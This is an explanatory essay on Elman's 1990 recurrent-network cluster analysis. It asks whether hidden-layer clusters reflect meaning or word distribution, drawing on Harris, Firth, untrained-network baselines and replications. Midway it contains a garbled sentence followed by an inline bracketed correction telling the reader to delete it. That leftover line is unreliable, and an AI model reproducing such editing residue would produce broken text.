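# Do Clusters in a Neural Network's Hidden Layer Show Shared Meaning or Shared Word Order?

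## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to ask it

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights until the output comes close to a target, which is often the next word when a network learns from sentences. Nobody specifies what numbers the hidden layers should produce, so researchers often look at those layers to find out what a network has learned from its text. One old method is to record the hidden layer's numbers for each word and group words with similar numbers into clusters. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman did this with a small network and obtained groups that looked like nouns, verbs, animals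 and foods.

Suppose that such a network places "dog" and "cat" close together, some way from "cookie" and far from "chase". One person says the network has learned part of what the words mean, since dogs and cats are both animals. Another says "dog" and "cat" merely appear in the same positions in the training sentences, and the hidden layer reflects those positions. If we replace every word with its own nonsense token, so that "dog" becomes "blick" and "cat" becomes "dax", and train a new network, "blick" will land next to "dax".

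Both people accept that the clusters exist. They disagree about what produced them and whether "meaning" is the right word for it, partly because they use some terms differently.

### Activation vectors and the distance between them

When a network processes a word, every hidden unit takes on a number. The list of those numbers, in a fixed order, is the activation vector for that word. Elman's network had 150 hidden units and so produced vectors of 150 numbers. A made-up hidden layer with three units is easier to follow:

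| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| cat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| eat | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| chase | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, so each word has a location, and "near" can have its everyday sense of straight-line distance. For two vectors **x** and **y** with *n* numbers each, the Euclidean distance is

$$d(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

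For "dog" and "cat" the differences are 0.1, 0 and −0.1, which gives a distance of about 0.14. For "dog" and "eat" the distance is about 1.14.

The other common measure ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. "Dog" and "cat" have a cosine of about 0.99, while "dog" and "eat" have a cosine of about 0.31.

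The measures agree here, but they can disagree. A word whose vector is half that of "dog" (0.4, 0.3, 0.05) matches "dog" perfectly by cosine, so it is closer than "cat" is. By Euclidean distance it is 0.50 away from "dog", more than three times as far as "cat". When checking the network's predictions, Elman reported a cosine alongside an error score because a prediction can have the right proportions but the wrong overall size.

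### Building the tree

Groups are hard to see in a table of distances, even with only 29 words. Hierarchical clustering turns the table into a tree. The usual version works from the bottom up and starts with every object in its own cluster, as *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) describes. It then joins the two closest clusters, calculates the distance from the new cluster to each of the others, and repeats until one cluster remains. The height of each join in the resulting diagram shows the distance between the two clusters joined, a convention that *Performance Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms* (2026) also follows.

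With the four words above and Euclidean distance, "dog" and "cat" join first, at 0.14, and "eat" and "chase" join next, at 0.17. Two clusters remain, and measuring the distance between them requires a rule. Single linkage uses the distance between the closest pair across the two clusters ("cat" and "chase", 0.93), complete linkage uses the farthest pair ("dog" and "eat", 1.14), and average linkage uses the mean over all four pairs (1.03). Ward's method, also popular, makes the join that adds least to the spread inside the clusters. In this example, every rule gives the same tree with a different height for the last join. In larger sets of words, the choice of rule can change which words end up together.

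The procedure returns a tree whatever the data look like. Somebody has to choose the number of clusters by cutting the tree at some height, using criteria from outside the tree. In *Revisiting Agglomerative Clustering*, Tokuda, Comin and Costa (2020) ran six linkage methods on artificial points that formed either one clump or two. Many of the methods reported two clusters where there was only one, though single linkage made this mistake less often. So a clean split into two branches is weak evidence on its own that the hidden layer holds two kinds of thing. A person also adds any branch labels, such as "animals", after looking at the words.

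### Grammar, sense and reference

The coarsest grouping the branches might correspond to is the syntactic category, a class of words that fit the same grammatical slot. "Dog", "rock" and "sincerity" all fit "the ___ surprised me", but "eat" does not. Verbs divide further by the objects they require, which linguists call subcategorization. "Sleep" takes no object, "devour" needs one, and "put" needs both an object and a place, so "Ermin put the book" sounds unfinished.

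A selectional restriction is another kind of limit, on which nouns make sense with a verb. "Eat" goes with foods, so "the dog ate the sincerity" doesn't make sense, even though it has every part the grammar requires.

Tabor and Hutchins (2000), in *Mapping the Syntax/Semantics Coastline*, draw the boundary between the two kinds of failure with a pair of word strings that the linguist Noam Chomsky contrasted in 1957:

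- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

English speakers can easily find the subject and verb of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but the sentence makes no sense. Green things have a color and ideas do not sleep, so it breaks selectional restrictions throughout. The same words in reverse order have no discernible structure. A sentence can therefore be grammatical without making sense.

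The boundary between syntax and semantics is less obvious to a learner that has only sentences to go on. Tabor and Hutchins ask why "Dogs moo" should count as a semantic error and "Dogs barks" as a syntactic one, when a learner could simply notice that neither occurs. They answer that both kinds of constraint affect the distribution of words, but syntax makes gross distinctions and semantics makes subtle ones. If they are right, a network could learn selectional restrictions the same way it learns grammar, only more faintly. This difference of degree does not settle whether what the network learns that way should be called "semantic".

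Reference is the relation between a word and the things in the world it stands for. "Dog" refers to dogs, and a person who knows the word can usually pick one out in a park. Elman acknowledged that the 1990 network had no information that could "ground" its categories in this way, since its input consisted only of words.

### The company a word keeps

The colleague's point about places in sentences can be stated exactly in terms of a word's distributional profile, which is the set of frequencies with which other words occur before and after it in a corpus (a body of text). In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) build a simple version by counting the words within four places of a target word on either side. In Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times, "sugar" 25 times and "computer" twice. For "strawberry", the same counts are 60, 19 and zero.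 "Digital" has "computer" nearby 1,670 times and "data" 1,683 times, and for "information" these counts are 3,325 and 3,982.

Each row of counts is a vector, so the distance measures apply to it, and the choice between them matters. Over the six context words that Jurafsky and Martin print, "digital" has a cosine of more than 0.99 with "information" and about 0.02 with "cherry". Euclidean distance instead puts "digital" nearer to "cherry" (about 2,400) than to "information" (about 2,850), because the counts for "information" are so much larger. With cosine, a table of counts is enough to group the fruits together and the computing words together, though few people would say that the table understands what the words mean.

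The idea that such counts are related to meaning is called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin say that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. They count "cat" and "dog" as similar words, even though the two aren't synonyms.

The hypothesis goes back to the linguists of the 1950s, and its most explicit early statement is Harris's *Distributional Structure* (1954). Harris defines a word's distribution as "the sum of all its environments", where an environment is the array of other elements, each in its position, with which the word makes up an utterance. For example, "oculist" shares nearly all its environments with "eye-doctor", except for odd sentences that contain both words, such as one explaining that "oculist" is a fancier name for "eye-doctor". It shares fewer with "lawyer", because people rarely mention having had their eyes examined by the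 same lawyer for twenty years. The comparison depends on how frequent such environments are, or on whether a speaker asked to fill the blank would offer "lawyer", regardless of whether the lawyer sentence could be true.

Harris then distinguished three cases. Two words with almost identical environments, except for sentences containing both, are synonyms. Two words that share only some environments differ in meaning, roughly in proportion to the difference in their environments. Two words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes. Comparing environments therefore yields closeness of meaning at one end of the scale and grammatical class at the other. Much of the later dispute over clusters concerns this ambiguity, since a short distance between two words does not show whether meaning or grammatical class produced it.

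Harris claimed that differences in distribution correlate with differences in meaning, not that the two are the same. Harris denied that language and meaning have identical structures, and that a list of a word's companions could fully define the word. But the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the pair "oculist" and "eye-doctor", thought that nobody could establish even distributional correlates of differences in meaning.

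Harris also remarks that meaning helps determine which words speakers choose, and that these choices add to the combinations a linguist later counts. "Oculist" often appears near "eyes" largely because oculists examine eyes. This complicates the colleague's position, because even if a cluster comes from word order, meaning may have shaped the sentences before any network processed them.

J. R. Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory* (1957). He was discussing the word "ass", as in "you silly ass", and made the fairly modest claim that its habitual company gives one of its meanings. Likewise, sentences about milking indicate part of the meaning of "cows" and separate it from "tigresses". Firth treated this as one of several levels of description. Another was the context of situation, which includes the people present, the relevant objects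 and the effect of what somebody says. A table of neighboring words contains none of that, so Firth gives little support to the view that a word's company is all of its meaning. Textbooks tend to cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, argue from a close reading that the two held distinct and in many ways divergent theories of meaning.

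### Two senses of "merely syntactic"

Firth's distinction between collocation and colligation helps clarify the phrase "merely syntactic". Collocations are "actual words in habitual company", such as "milk" with "cows". Colligations are relations between grammatical categories, such as the one in "I watched him" between a first-person pronoun, a past-tense transitive verb and a pronoun in its object form. To show what grammar contributes by itself, Firth made up sentences like "My doctor's great grandfather will be singeing the cat's wings", which has normal colligations despite its absurd collocations.

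Somebody who calls a cluster "merely syntactic" may mean only that it reflects colligation, with words grouped by grammatical slot and nothing finer. If so, the hidden layer should treat "dog", "cat", "rock" and "cookie" alike, because all four are nouns that can follow "the". A stable division between animals and foods among the nouns would refute this claim.

In the broad sense, "syntactic" covers any fact about which tokens occur next to which. This includes the fact that "eat" often precedes "cookie" but hardly ever "rock", which Tabor and Hutchins would call semantic. The claim that clusters are syntactic in this sense is far harder to refute, because a network that receives only tokens in order has no other data to learn from. Elman listed selectional restrictions and discourse considerations, alongside grammar, among the things that jointly determine word order, so the term "word order"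 alone does not show which sense is meant.

I suspect is not needed here to see how the two people from the opening can talk past each other.

[Correction: delete the sentence just above, which is garbled. The text continues from here.]

The two people from the opening can easily misunderstand each other because they use "merely syntactic" in different senses. One sees animals and foods in separate branches and concludes that the clusters are not merely syntactic, which is right in the narrow sense. The colleague meant the broad sense, so the separate branches don't change the colleague's mind. The nonsense corpus of "blick" and "dax" does not help them, because it preserves both kinds of fact. "Blick" follows exactly the words that "dog" used to follow, including verbs of chasing and feeding.

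### Three hypotheses

It is better to drop the phrase and separate three claims about what the clusters reflect.

1. The slot hypothesis: clusters reflect grammatical slots, meaning syntactic category and subcategorization. "Dog" is near "cat" because both are nouns, and "rock" should be about as near.
2. The profile hypothesis: clusters reflect the whole distributional profile, including selectional restrictions. "Dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "rock" because dogs and cats sleep, eat and chase things in the training sentences and rocks do not.
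3. The meaning hypothesis: clusters reflect meaning in a sense that goes beyond the profile. Something about dogs and cats that the co-occurrence of words does not exhaust helps to bring their vectors together.

All three accounts predict that "dog" will lie near "cat", so the observation that started the dispute cannot settle it. Distinguishing slots from profiles requires comparing words within a grammatical category that share a slot but have different companions. Distinguishing profiles from meaning is harder. It requires cases where the two differ, such as a pair of words with the same companions but different meanings, and some account of what meaning includes beyond a profile. Reference is the obvious candidate, though theories of meaning differ on whether it is required.

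Whether the third hypothesis adds anything to the profile hypothesis depends on what one takes meaning to be. Sahlgren (2008, *Italian Journal of Linguistics*) argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach. On that view, strong evidence for the profile hypothesis is already evidence of meaning, and the third hypothesis adds nothing. Someone who thinks that knowing the word "dog" involves some connection with dogs will not accept those assumptions. For that person, the profile hypothesis could be true of every cluster in the network and the question about meaning would still be open.

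## How Elman's cluster analysis was done and what it showed

Elman used a computer program to generate the sentences rather than taking them from books or conversation. The program built them from 29 words, using a list of word classes. "Man" and "woman" belong to the class NOUN-HUM, "cookie" to NOUN-FOOD, and "smash" to VERB-DESTROY. Some words belong to more than one class. For example, "see" is both a transitive verb and a verb of perception.

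The program also had a list of templates, each naming two or three classes in order. It made 10,000 sentences by choosing templates at random and filling each slot with a random word from the named class. The template NOUN-HUM VERB-EAT NOUN-FOOD might give "woman eat cookie", and NOUN-HUM VERB-INTRAN, which ends in an intransitive verb, might give "man sleep". The sentences had no articles, plurals or tenses. Elman then joined them into one stream with nothing to mark the boundaries, so part of it runs "woman smash plate cat move man break car".

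The stream is about 27,500 words long, though the paper's totals differ slightly. The paper's text mentions 13 classes and 15 templates, while its tables list 12 and 16. Four of the 16 templates have two words and the other twelve have three, so using them equally often would give 27,500 words.

Each word entered the network as a list of 31 numbers, with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else (two positions were spare). All the words were therefore equally far apart at the input, with a cosine of 0 between any two. "Cat" was no closer to "dog" than to "smash", and the order of the words was the only information the input gave about grammar or meaning.

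### The network and its training

Elman used a simple recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and receives a copy of its own previous hidden state along with each new word. It had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units, plus 150 "context" units to hold the copy. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the update rule for this design. In slightly different notation, it is

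$$\mathbf{h}_t=\sigma\left(W\mathbf{x}_t+U\mathbf{h}_{t-1}+\mathbf{b}\right)$$

$$\mathbf{y}_t=\sigma\left(V\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{c}\right)$$

**x**ₜ is the current word, **h**ₜ is the activation vector of the hidden layer, and **y**ₜ is the output. Training adjusts the tables of weights *W*, *U* and *V* and the constants **b** and **c**. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts each unit's total to a value between 0 and 1.

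The term *U***h**ₜ₋₁ gives the network its memory. The templates allow only a food after "woman eat", but a person, an animal or a food after "dragon eat". The current input is "eat" in both cases, so the network can distinguish them only by using the copied state.

At each word, the network had to output the code of the next word. Elman then used back-propagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error, to adjust the weights slightly. He trained the network on six passes through the whole stream.

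### How well it predicted

Nobody could predict this stream perfectly, because the program chose words at random. The raw error against the actual next word fell from about 15.5 to 0.88, only a little below the 1.0 that a network would score by turning off every output unit.

Elman therefore built a fairer target, the likelihood of each possible next word. For each word in a sentence, he collected all the sentences in the corpus that were identical up to that point and counted which words came next. For "woman" at the start of a sentence, the likelihoods are the shares of sentences beginning with "woman" that continue with "eat", "smash" and so on. The network's error against these likelihoods was 0.053 (standard deviation 0.100), and the mean cosine between its outputs and the likelihoods was 0.916 (standard deviation 0.123).

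So the network came close to the right proportions in most contexts. This fit shows that it had learned a lot about which words follow which. It gives no reason to think the network had learned anything else, since the likelihoods are themselves counts of word sequences.

### From 27,500 vectors to a tree of 29 words

Elman froze the network's weights, ran the stream through it once more and saved the hidden layer's activation vector at every word. Each word had nearly a thousand vectors on average, which differed because the preceding words differed. Elman then averaged the vectors for each of the 29 words and applied hierarchical clustering to the averages.

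The tree has one large branch of verbs and one of nouns. The verbs divide into those that require a direct object, those that never take one, and those that can appear with or without one. The nouns divide into animates and inanimates. The animates divide into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimates form three groups: breakable things, edible things, and nouns such as "rock" that can be the subject of a sentence like "rock move".

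These descriptions are Elman's. His tree labels "dragon" and "monster" as large animals, while the generating program called them NOUN-AGRESS, short for aggressive. The stream contains no information about size or temper. It distinguishes these words by placing them before verbs such as "break" and "smash", so "large" and "aggressive" are both interpretations of that pattern.

### The classes were already in the templates

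The templates also account for the other noun groups. The following table lists the companions that the sixteen templates allow each class of noun within a sentence, with one typical verb for each class of verb:

| Nouns | Verbs they come before | Verbs they come after |
|---|---|---|
| man, woman | eat, smell, smash, sleep, chase, move | chase, eat |
| cat, mouse | eat, chase, move | chase, eat |
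| dragon, monster | eat, smash | none |
| cookie, bread | none | eat |
| glass, plate | none | smash |
| book, rock | move | smell, move |

In this corpus, edible nouns are those that appear only after "eat", and breakable nouns are those that appear after verbs like "smash". Elman wrote these selectional restrictions into the program as rules about which word classes may occur together, and the network recovered them from the sentences the rules produced. This is an achievement for a system that began with 29 unrelated codes, but the groups in the tree cannot be evidence of anything about cookies or plates beyond those rules.

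The table also helps distinguish between the three hypotheses about what clusters reflect. The separation of foods from breakables is good evidence against the slot hypothesis, which says that only grammatical slots matter. Both classes appear only as objects, and they differ only in the verbs before them. This favors the profile hypothesis, which says that the particular words around a word matter too. The separation of animals from foods is weaker evidence, because animals can begin a sentence in this corpus and foods never do, so grammatical role alone could separate them.

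The corpus cannot test the meaning hypothesis, because a word's meaning and the words it appears with never diverge in it. Two words that belong to the same classes, as "man" and "woman" appear to, are interchangeable in every template. Any distance between them comes from the program's random choices or the network's random starting weights.

Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, trained the same type of network on 5 million words of speech to children up to three years old, instead of sentences built from hand-written templates. They too found categorical and hierarchical structure in the learned vectors, so such trees do not require an artificial corpus. It is still unclear whether the structure reflects shared meaning or only which words appear near each other, since parents also talk about eating cookies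 and seldom about eating plates.

### Two statements about meaning

Elman says of the tree that "the content of the categories is not known to the network", because nothing grounds them in the world. Elman suggests that a more realistic model would learn about its surroundings as well as about sentences, and that the meanings of words would come from associations between the two.

A few pages later, Elman writes that the representations reflected "aspects of the words' meaning as well as their grammatical category" and cites the tree as the evidence.

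The two remarks are compatible if meaning has several parts and context is one of them. Elman calls context "an important component of meaning" in the simulation and supports this with an invented word, "zog". When "zog" replaced "man" in the sentences, it landed where "man" had been in the clusters. On this reading, the network learned the part of meaning that consists of how a word is used with other words, and had no access to the rest. The second remark then adds only the name "meaning" to the profile hypothesis. A reader who sees it without the first could easily take it as a claim about the meaning hypothesis.

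### Tony Plate's objection

In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's objection that averaging can make words of the same category look alike even in a network that has learned nothing. This challenges the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that learning produced the tree.

The update rule shows why. Since the code for a word contains a single 1, *W***x**ₜ is just the column of *W* that belongs to the current word. Call that column **w**ₖ for word *k*. In an untrained network with small random weights, the totals stay near zero, where σ(*z*) is close to ½ + *z*/4. Averaging over every occurrence of word *k* then gives

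$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_k\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14\left(\mathbf{w}_k+U\mathbf{m}_k+\mathbf{b}\right)$$

where **m**ₖ is the average hidden state just before word *k* arrives. For two words *k* and *l*, the constants cancel:

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}}_k-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_l\approx\tfrac14(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_l)+\tfrac14U(\mathbf{m}_k-\mathbf{m}_l)$$

With 150 hidden units, the difference between two random columns has roughly the same length for every pair of words, so **w**ₖ − **w**ₗ separates all pairs about equally. The size of the term with *U* varies from pair to pair. Applying the update rule one step earlier shows that **m**ₖ is mostly a weighted average of the columns of the words that come just before *k*, with fainter traces of earlier words. "Cookie" and "bread" both follow "eat", so their **m** vectors are nearly the same and the term almost vanishes. "Cookie" and "plate" follow different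 verbs, so the term adds to their distance. A clustering program will therefore tend to join "cookie" to "bread" before joining it to "plate", even though the network is untrained.

It is harder to say how strong this effect would be. With small starting weights, the term with *U* is much smaller than the other term, and the length of **w**ₖ − **w**ₗ varies by chance by about 5 percent from pair to pair. This variation could hide the pattern, which would be clearer with larger starting weights.

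The derivation also implies that Plate's objection is stronger for some parts of the tree than for others, because an untrained network's averages depend only on what comes before a word. Foods and breakables differ in what comes before them, so the clearest evidence for the profile hypothesis is also among the easiest to produce without learning. The objection is weaker for verbs. In the templates, intransitive verbs such as "sleep" and perception verbs such as "smell" both follow human nouns only. They differ in whether an object comes afterward, and an untrained network's state cannot depend on a later word. Words that belong to several classes blur this contrast, but a clear division of the verbs by their need for an object suggests learning.

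### What Elman's reply leaves open

In response to the objection, Elman repeated the analysis without averaging, clustering all of the roughly 27,500 individual vectors. He reported that the tree would be the same, except that each word's branch would divide further into the word's separate occurrences. No occurrence fell into another word's branch.

This result shows that the averages did not hide a jumble of overlapping vectors, but it does not show that training caused the grouping. In an untrained network, two occurrences of "boy" share the column **w** for "boy" and differ only through the previous state, while an occurrence of "boy" and one of "plate" also differ in their columns. Individual vectors will therefore tend to group by word before any training. The upper branches may also still reflect averaging if the clustering program uses average linkage.

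Elman's closer look at "boy" and "girl" shows how much an individual vector depends on earlier input. Within each word's branch, occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly clustered together, as did those at the end, which were grouped further by the words before them. Plate's objection therefore calls for a comparison with an untrained network of the same design, run on the same stream.

### What untrained networks do

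Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had already made a similar comparison on simpler material in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*. They used strings of letters from a small artificial grammar and clustered the individual hidden states at several stages of training. Before training, each letter already had its own cluster, subdivided by the letters that had preceded it. The distances were small but the structure was clear, so an untrained network can evidently pass Elman's test for individual vectors.

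After 100 training passes through the strings, letters that allow similar continuations had moved closer together, such as "T" and "V", which can both precede another "V". By about 700 passes, the network also separated two uses of the same letter that lead to different continuations. In a longer report on this work, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland attribute the result to both the incoming symbols, which affect the hidden state whatever the task, and back-propagation, which makes hidden states more alike when they need to produce similar predictions.

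Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, was much more sceptical. Kolen argued that clustering, the finding most often credited to the training of recurrent networks, does not depend on training, and cited Elman's 1990 paper as one of the studies in this tradition. Kolen gave a network with two hidden units random weights and, without training it, ran through it every string of up to eight letters from a similar grammar. The network's states clustered by the last two letters of the string. Those two letters are enough to identify the position in that grammar, so the network looked as if it had discovered the grammar's structure.

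Tiňo and colleagues proved why this happens. If the weights are small enough, each new symbol shrinks the distance between any two hidden states by at least a constant factor *C* below 1. Two histories that end in the same *r* symbols then lead to states no farther apart than

$$C^{\,r}\sqrt{N}$$

where *N* is the number of hidden units. With 150 units and a *C* of 0.5, two states can be at most 12.2 apart to begin with, and at most 0.77 apart after four shared words. Recent words dominate the state, and older ones fade.

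They also measured how useful such untrained states are for prediction. They grouped a network's hidden states into clusters, counted which symbol followed each cluster, and used the counts to predict new material. On a sequence of fluctuations from a laser, the average surprise per symbol (lower is better) was 0.17 with untrained states and 0.14 with trained ones. On an artificial language built like nested brackets, training lowered the score much more, from 0.68 to 0.51. They therefore advise using the untrained network as the null model, the baseline for deciding what training has added.

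Kolen's argument explains why occurrences of the same word lie together, and why histories with the same recent words do. It does not fully explain Elman's tree, which also groups *different* words. In an untrained network, the columns for "chase" and "smash" are unrelated, so only the shared history can draw their states closer.

The closest thing to a direct test on language-like material is *Organization of the state space of a simple recurrent network* (Čerňanský, Beňušková and Makula, 2007), which compared the states of such networks before and after training on recursive linguistic structures. Before training, the clusters corresponded to recent sequences of individual words, but after training the states were organized by word category and grammatical subcategory. This is good evidence that the grouping of different words into classes comes from learning, at least for grammatical classes.

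It is still unclear how much of Elman's noun branch came from averaging. None of these studies averaged an untrained network's states over the sentences about cookies and plates, although a laptop could now do this in seconds. If foods and breakables separated in the untrained network too, their separation in the 1990 tree would not be evidence of learning.

### Following the states through a sentence

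Averages and trees also leave out how a state changes as a sentence unfolds. Elman (1991) noted this limitation of clustering in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* and turned to principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting a sentence along one or two of these directions shows its path through the space of hidden states.

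The new network had 70 hidden units and learned sentences with relative clauses, such as "boy who boys chase chases boy". The verb "chases" has to agree with the first "boy", even though a clause with its own plural noun and verb separates them. Elman compared this sentence's path with that of "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second principal component, the two paths stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase" and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters for prediction.

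In an untrained network with small weights, by contrast, each shared word would shrink the gap between the two states. Keeping the gap open for as long as the task requires is therefore stronger evidence of learning than a cluster of averages. However, the network had learned grammar here. Apart from number agreement, the 1991 sentences allowed any noun with any verb, so they contained no patterns that would set foods or breakable things apart from other nouns.

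## Comparing the clusters with plain word statistics

An untrained network shows how much of the clustering occurs without learning. A researcher can also check the claim without a network, by counting which words occur before and after each word in the training corpus. The researcher gives these distributional profiles to the same clustering program and compares the resulting tree with the network's. The counts serve as a baseline, a simpler system or statistic that lacks the ability being tested and shows how high a score is possible without it.

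If the counts alone grouped "cookie" with "bread" and "glass" with "plate", finding the same groups in the network's tree would not be evidence that the network had learned anything beyond those counts.

### Chater and Conkey's replication

In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) ran this check on Elman's grammar. They first trained a new simple recurrent network with 29 input units, one per word, and 150 hidden units. Its error, measured against the likelihood of each next word given the sentence so far, was 0.2, compared with 0.05 for Elman's network.

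They suggest the input codes may explain the gap, because they believed Elman had given each word a random string of bits. But Elman's 1990 paper reports that each word's string contained a single 1, as in their own network, so the explanation fails for that simulation. The starting weights are another possible cause. On a different task in the same paper, small starting weights slowed learning in this type of network.

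When Chater and Conkey averaged the hidden vectors by current word, as Elman had, the resulting tree separated nouns from verbs poorly and mixed up some of the classes within each. They reasoned that the hidden layer has to store whatever earlier input helps with prediction, so the current word may not be the best basis for grouping. They tried two alternatives. One averaged the hidden vectors by the word the network had to predict, so the vector for "cookie" came from the hidden vectors just before "cookie" arrived. The other averaged the change in the hidden vector that each word caused.

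Each method has a counterpart that a researcher can calculate directly from the corpus:

| Hidden vectors averaged by | Corpus statistic | The network's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Current word | Probability of each next word | Nouns and verbs poorly separated |
| Word to be predicted | Probability of each preceding word | Nouns apart from verbs; kinds of noun very well separated, kinds of verb less so |
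| Current word, using the change of state | Expected change in the next-word probabilities | About as good as grouping by the word to be predicted |

To write the statistics out, let *p*ₖ(*j*) be the probability that word *j* follows word *k*, and *q*ₖ(*i*) the probability that word *i* precedes it. One simple version of the third statistic subtracts the average prediction before *k* arrives from the prediction afterward:

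$$\Delta_k(j)=p_k(j)-\sum_i q_k(i)\,p_i(j)$$

Chater and Conkey clustered the words by their next-word probabilities and got a tree very similar to the network's tree for the current word, with the same faults. They reported similar matches for the other two statistics. They concluded that the network was successfully sampling the statistics of its input, and that the data limited the quality of the clusters more than the network did. They also predicted that a more powerful training method, which sends errors back through several time steps, would give similar clusters.

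Elman's templates explain much of this pattern. "Cookie", "plate" and "sleep" all end their sentences, and the program chose the next sentence at random, so all three have the same next-word probabilities. These probabilities cannot separate foods from breakable things, or either from an intransitive verb, so the mixing of nouns and verbs is unsurprising. Preceding words do separate the three, but they cannot separate "sleep" from "smell", which fits the weaker separation of the verbs.

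This makes it puzzling that Elman's original tree separated foods from breakables, even though Elman averaged by current word. Next-word probabilities cannot have produced that division. The prediction task also doesn't require the network to retain the verb after the object arrives, because the sentence is over. The division most likely comes from a trace of the verb in the copied hidden state, which is the effect behind Tony Plate's objection.

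Plate's objection also applies to the better trees in the replication. Grouping by the word to be predicted amounts to clustering the **m**ₖ vectors from the earlier derivation. In an untrained network, these vectors depend mostly on which words come just before *k*, so clustering them should be close to clustering the preceding-word probabilities. An untrained network might also have produced the tidy noun groups.

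### Counting words in newsgroup text

Simple counts recover the classes in Elman's corpus, which is unsurprising because the corpus came from 16 templates. Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, tried the same approach on 40 million words from USENET newsgroups, which were early internet discussion boards. For each of the 1,000 most common words, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after, which gave each word a profile of 600 numbers.

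They compared profiles using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the counts with their ranks before correlating them, because they wanted a measure that ignores how common a word is. For example, if somebody randomly replaced each "dog" in a corpus with "blick" nine times out of ten and "dax" otherwise, the two new words should still come out as similar.

The large branches of the tree closely matched standard grammatical classes, such as nouns, adjectives, prepositions and auxiliary verbs. Finch and Chater set aside a few items with no clear class, such as single letters and "edu", and judged that fewer than 5 percent of the rest were in the wrong branch. They had named the branches themselves, after the most common class in each. They had also chosen rank correlation from several candidate measures because it gave a hierarchy in line with orthodox linguistics. Their knowledge of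 the standard classes therefore helped shape the baseline, although no measure could produce such a tree from counts that lacked the information.

The smaller branches often grouped words by sense. One held countries, including India, China, Japan and Kuwait, and another held computing terms such as "software", "database" and "keyboard". "Thus" was near "therefore", and "finally" was near "eventually". These groups came from narrow windows and very common context words, which one might expect to reveal only grammar. However, the adjective branch listed "different" beside "similar" and "high" beside "low". Opposites fit the same contexts, so a small distance doesn't show that two words mean the same thing.

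In *Distributional Information*, Redington, Chater and Finch (1998) later applied this approach to a large corpus of speech to children and found that distributional information is a powerful cue to grammatical class. Their result and the newsgroup tree are evidence that producing noun and verb clusters doesn't require a neural network. Finch and Chater went further and questioned how much statistical analysis Elman's network was doing, since counts of adjacent word pairs gave equally good clusters.

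They also expected Elman's approach to struggle with realistic grammars and large vocabularies, because prediction would become too hard to learn. Huebner and Willits's results on real speech have since shown otherwise, and much larger networks now learn by predicting text.

### Clark's hope and Thornton's objection

The philosopher Andy Clark had seen a bigger role for cluster analysis in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990). A competence theory describes the abstract structure of the solution to a problem without specifying the procedure for carrying it out. A grammar, the usual example, specifies the well-formed sentences of a language, which many different programs could recognize. Clark explains that classical cognitive science expected the mind's procedures to rely on explicit or tacit knowledge of such a theory. Connectionist research, which models the mind with neural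 networks, departed from that picture, but Clark suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory".

A tree with branches for nouns and verbs is appealing because it looks like the start of a grammar, which nobody can read directly from thousands of weights. Elman's tree is only a start because it gives the word classes but not the templates for combining them.

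In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) argued that the word counts undermined this hope. If plain statistics give the same linguistic categories, analyses like Elman's mainly describe the environment in which the network learned rather than the network itself. Thornton still saw value in the categories, because if natural categories in general rest on statistical regularities, a statistical account of them could help explain concepts as well as networks.

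The evidence is narrower than Thornton's summary implies. Chater and Conkey concluded from a 29-word language that the network samples the statistics of its input, but Thornton credits this finding to Finch and Chater. Finch and Chater's newsgroup study clustered ordinary English and did not train an Elman network on it. Together, the two studies show that the network's clusters can match counts from an artificial corpus, and that counts from real text also reflect grammatical categories.

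The replication is also a counterexample to a strong reading of Thornton's conclusion. Elman's network and Chater and Conkey's network learned from the same grammar, yet averaging hidden states by current word gave a good tree for one and a poor tree for the other. The training sentences alone cannot explain this difference. Comparisons between trained and untrained networks support the same conclusion, since both read the same sentences but only the trained ones group states by word class.

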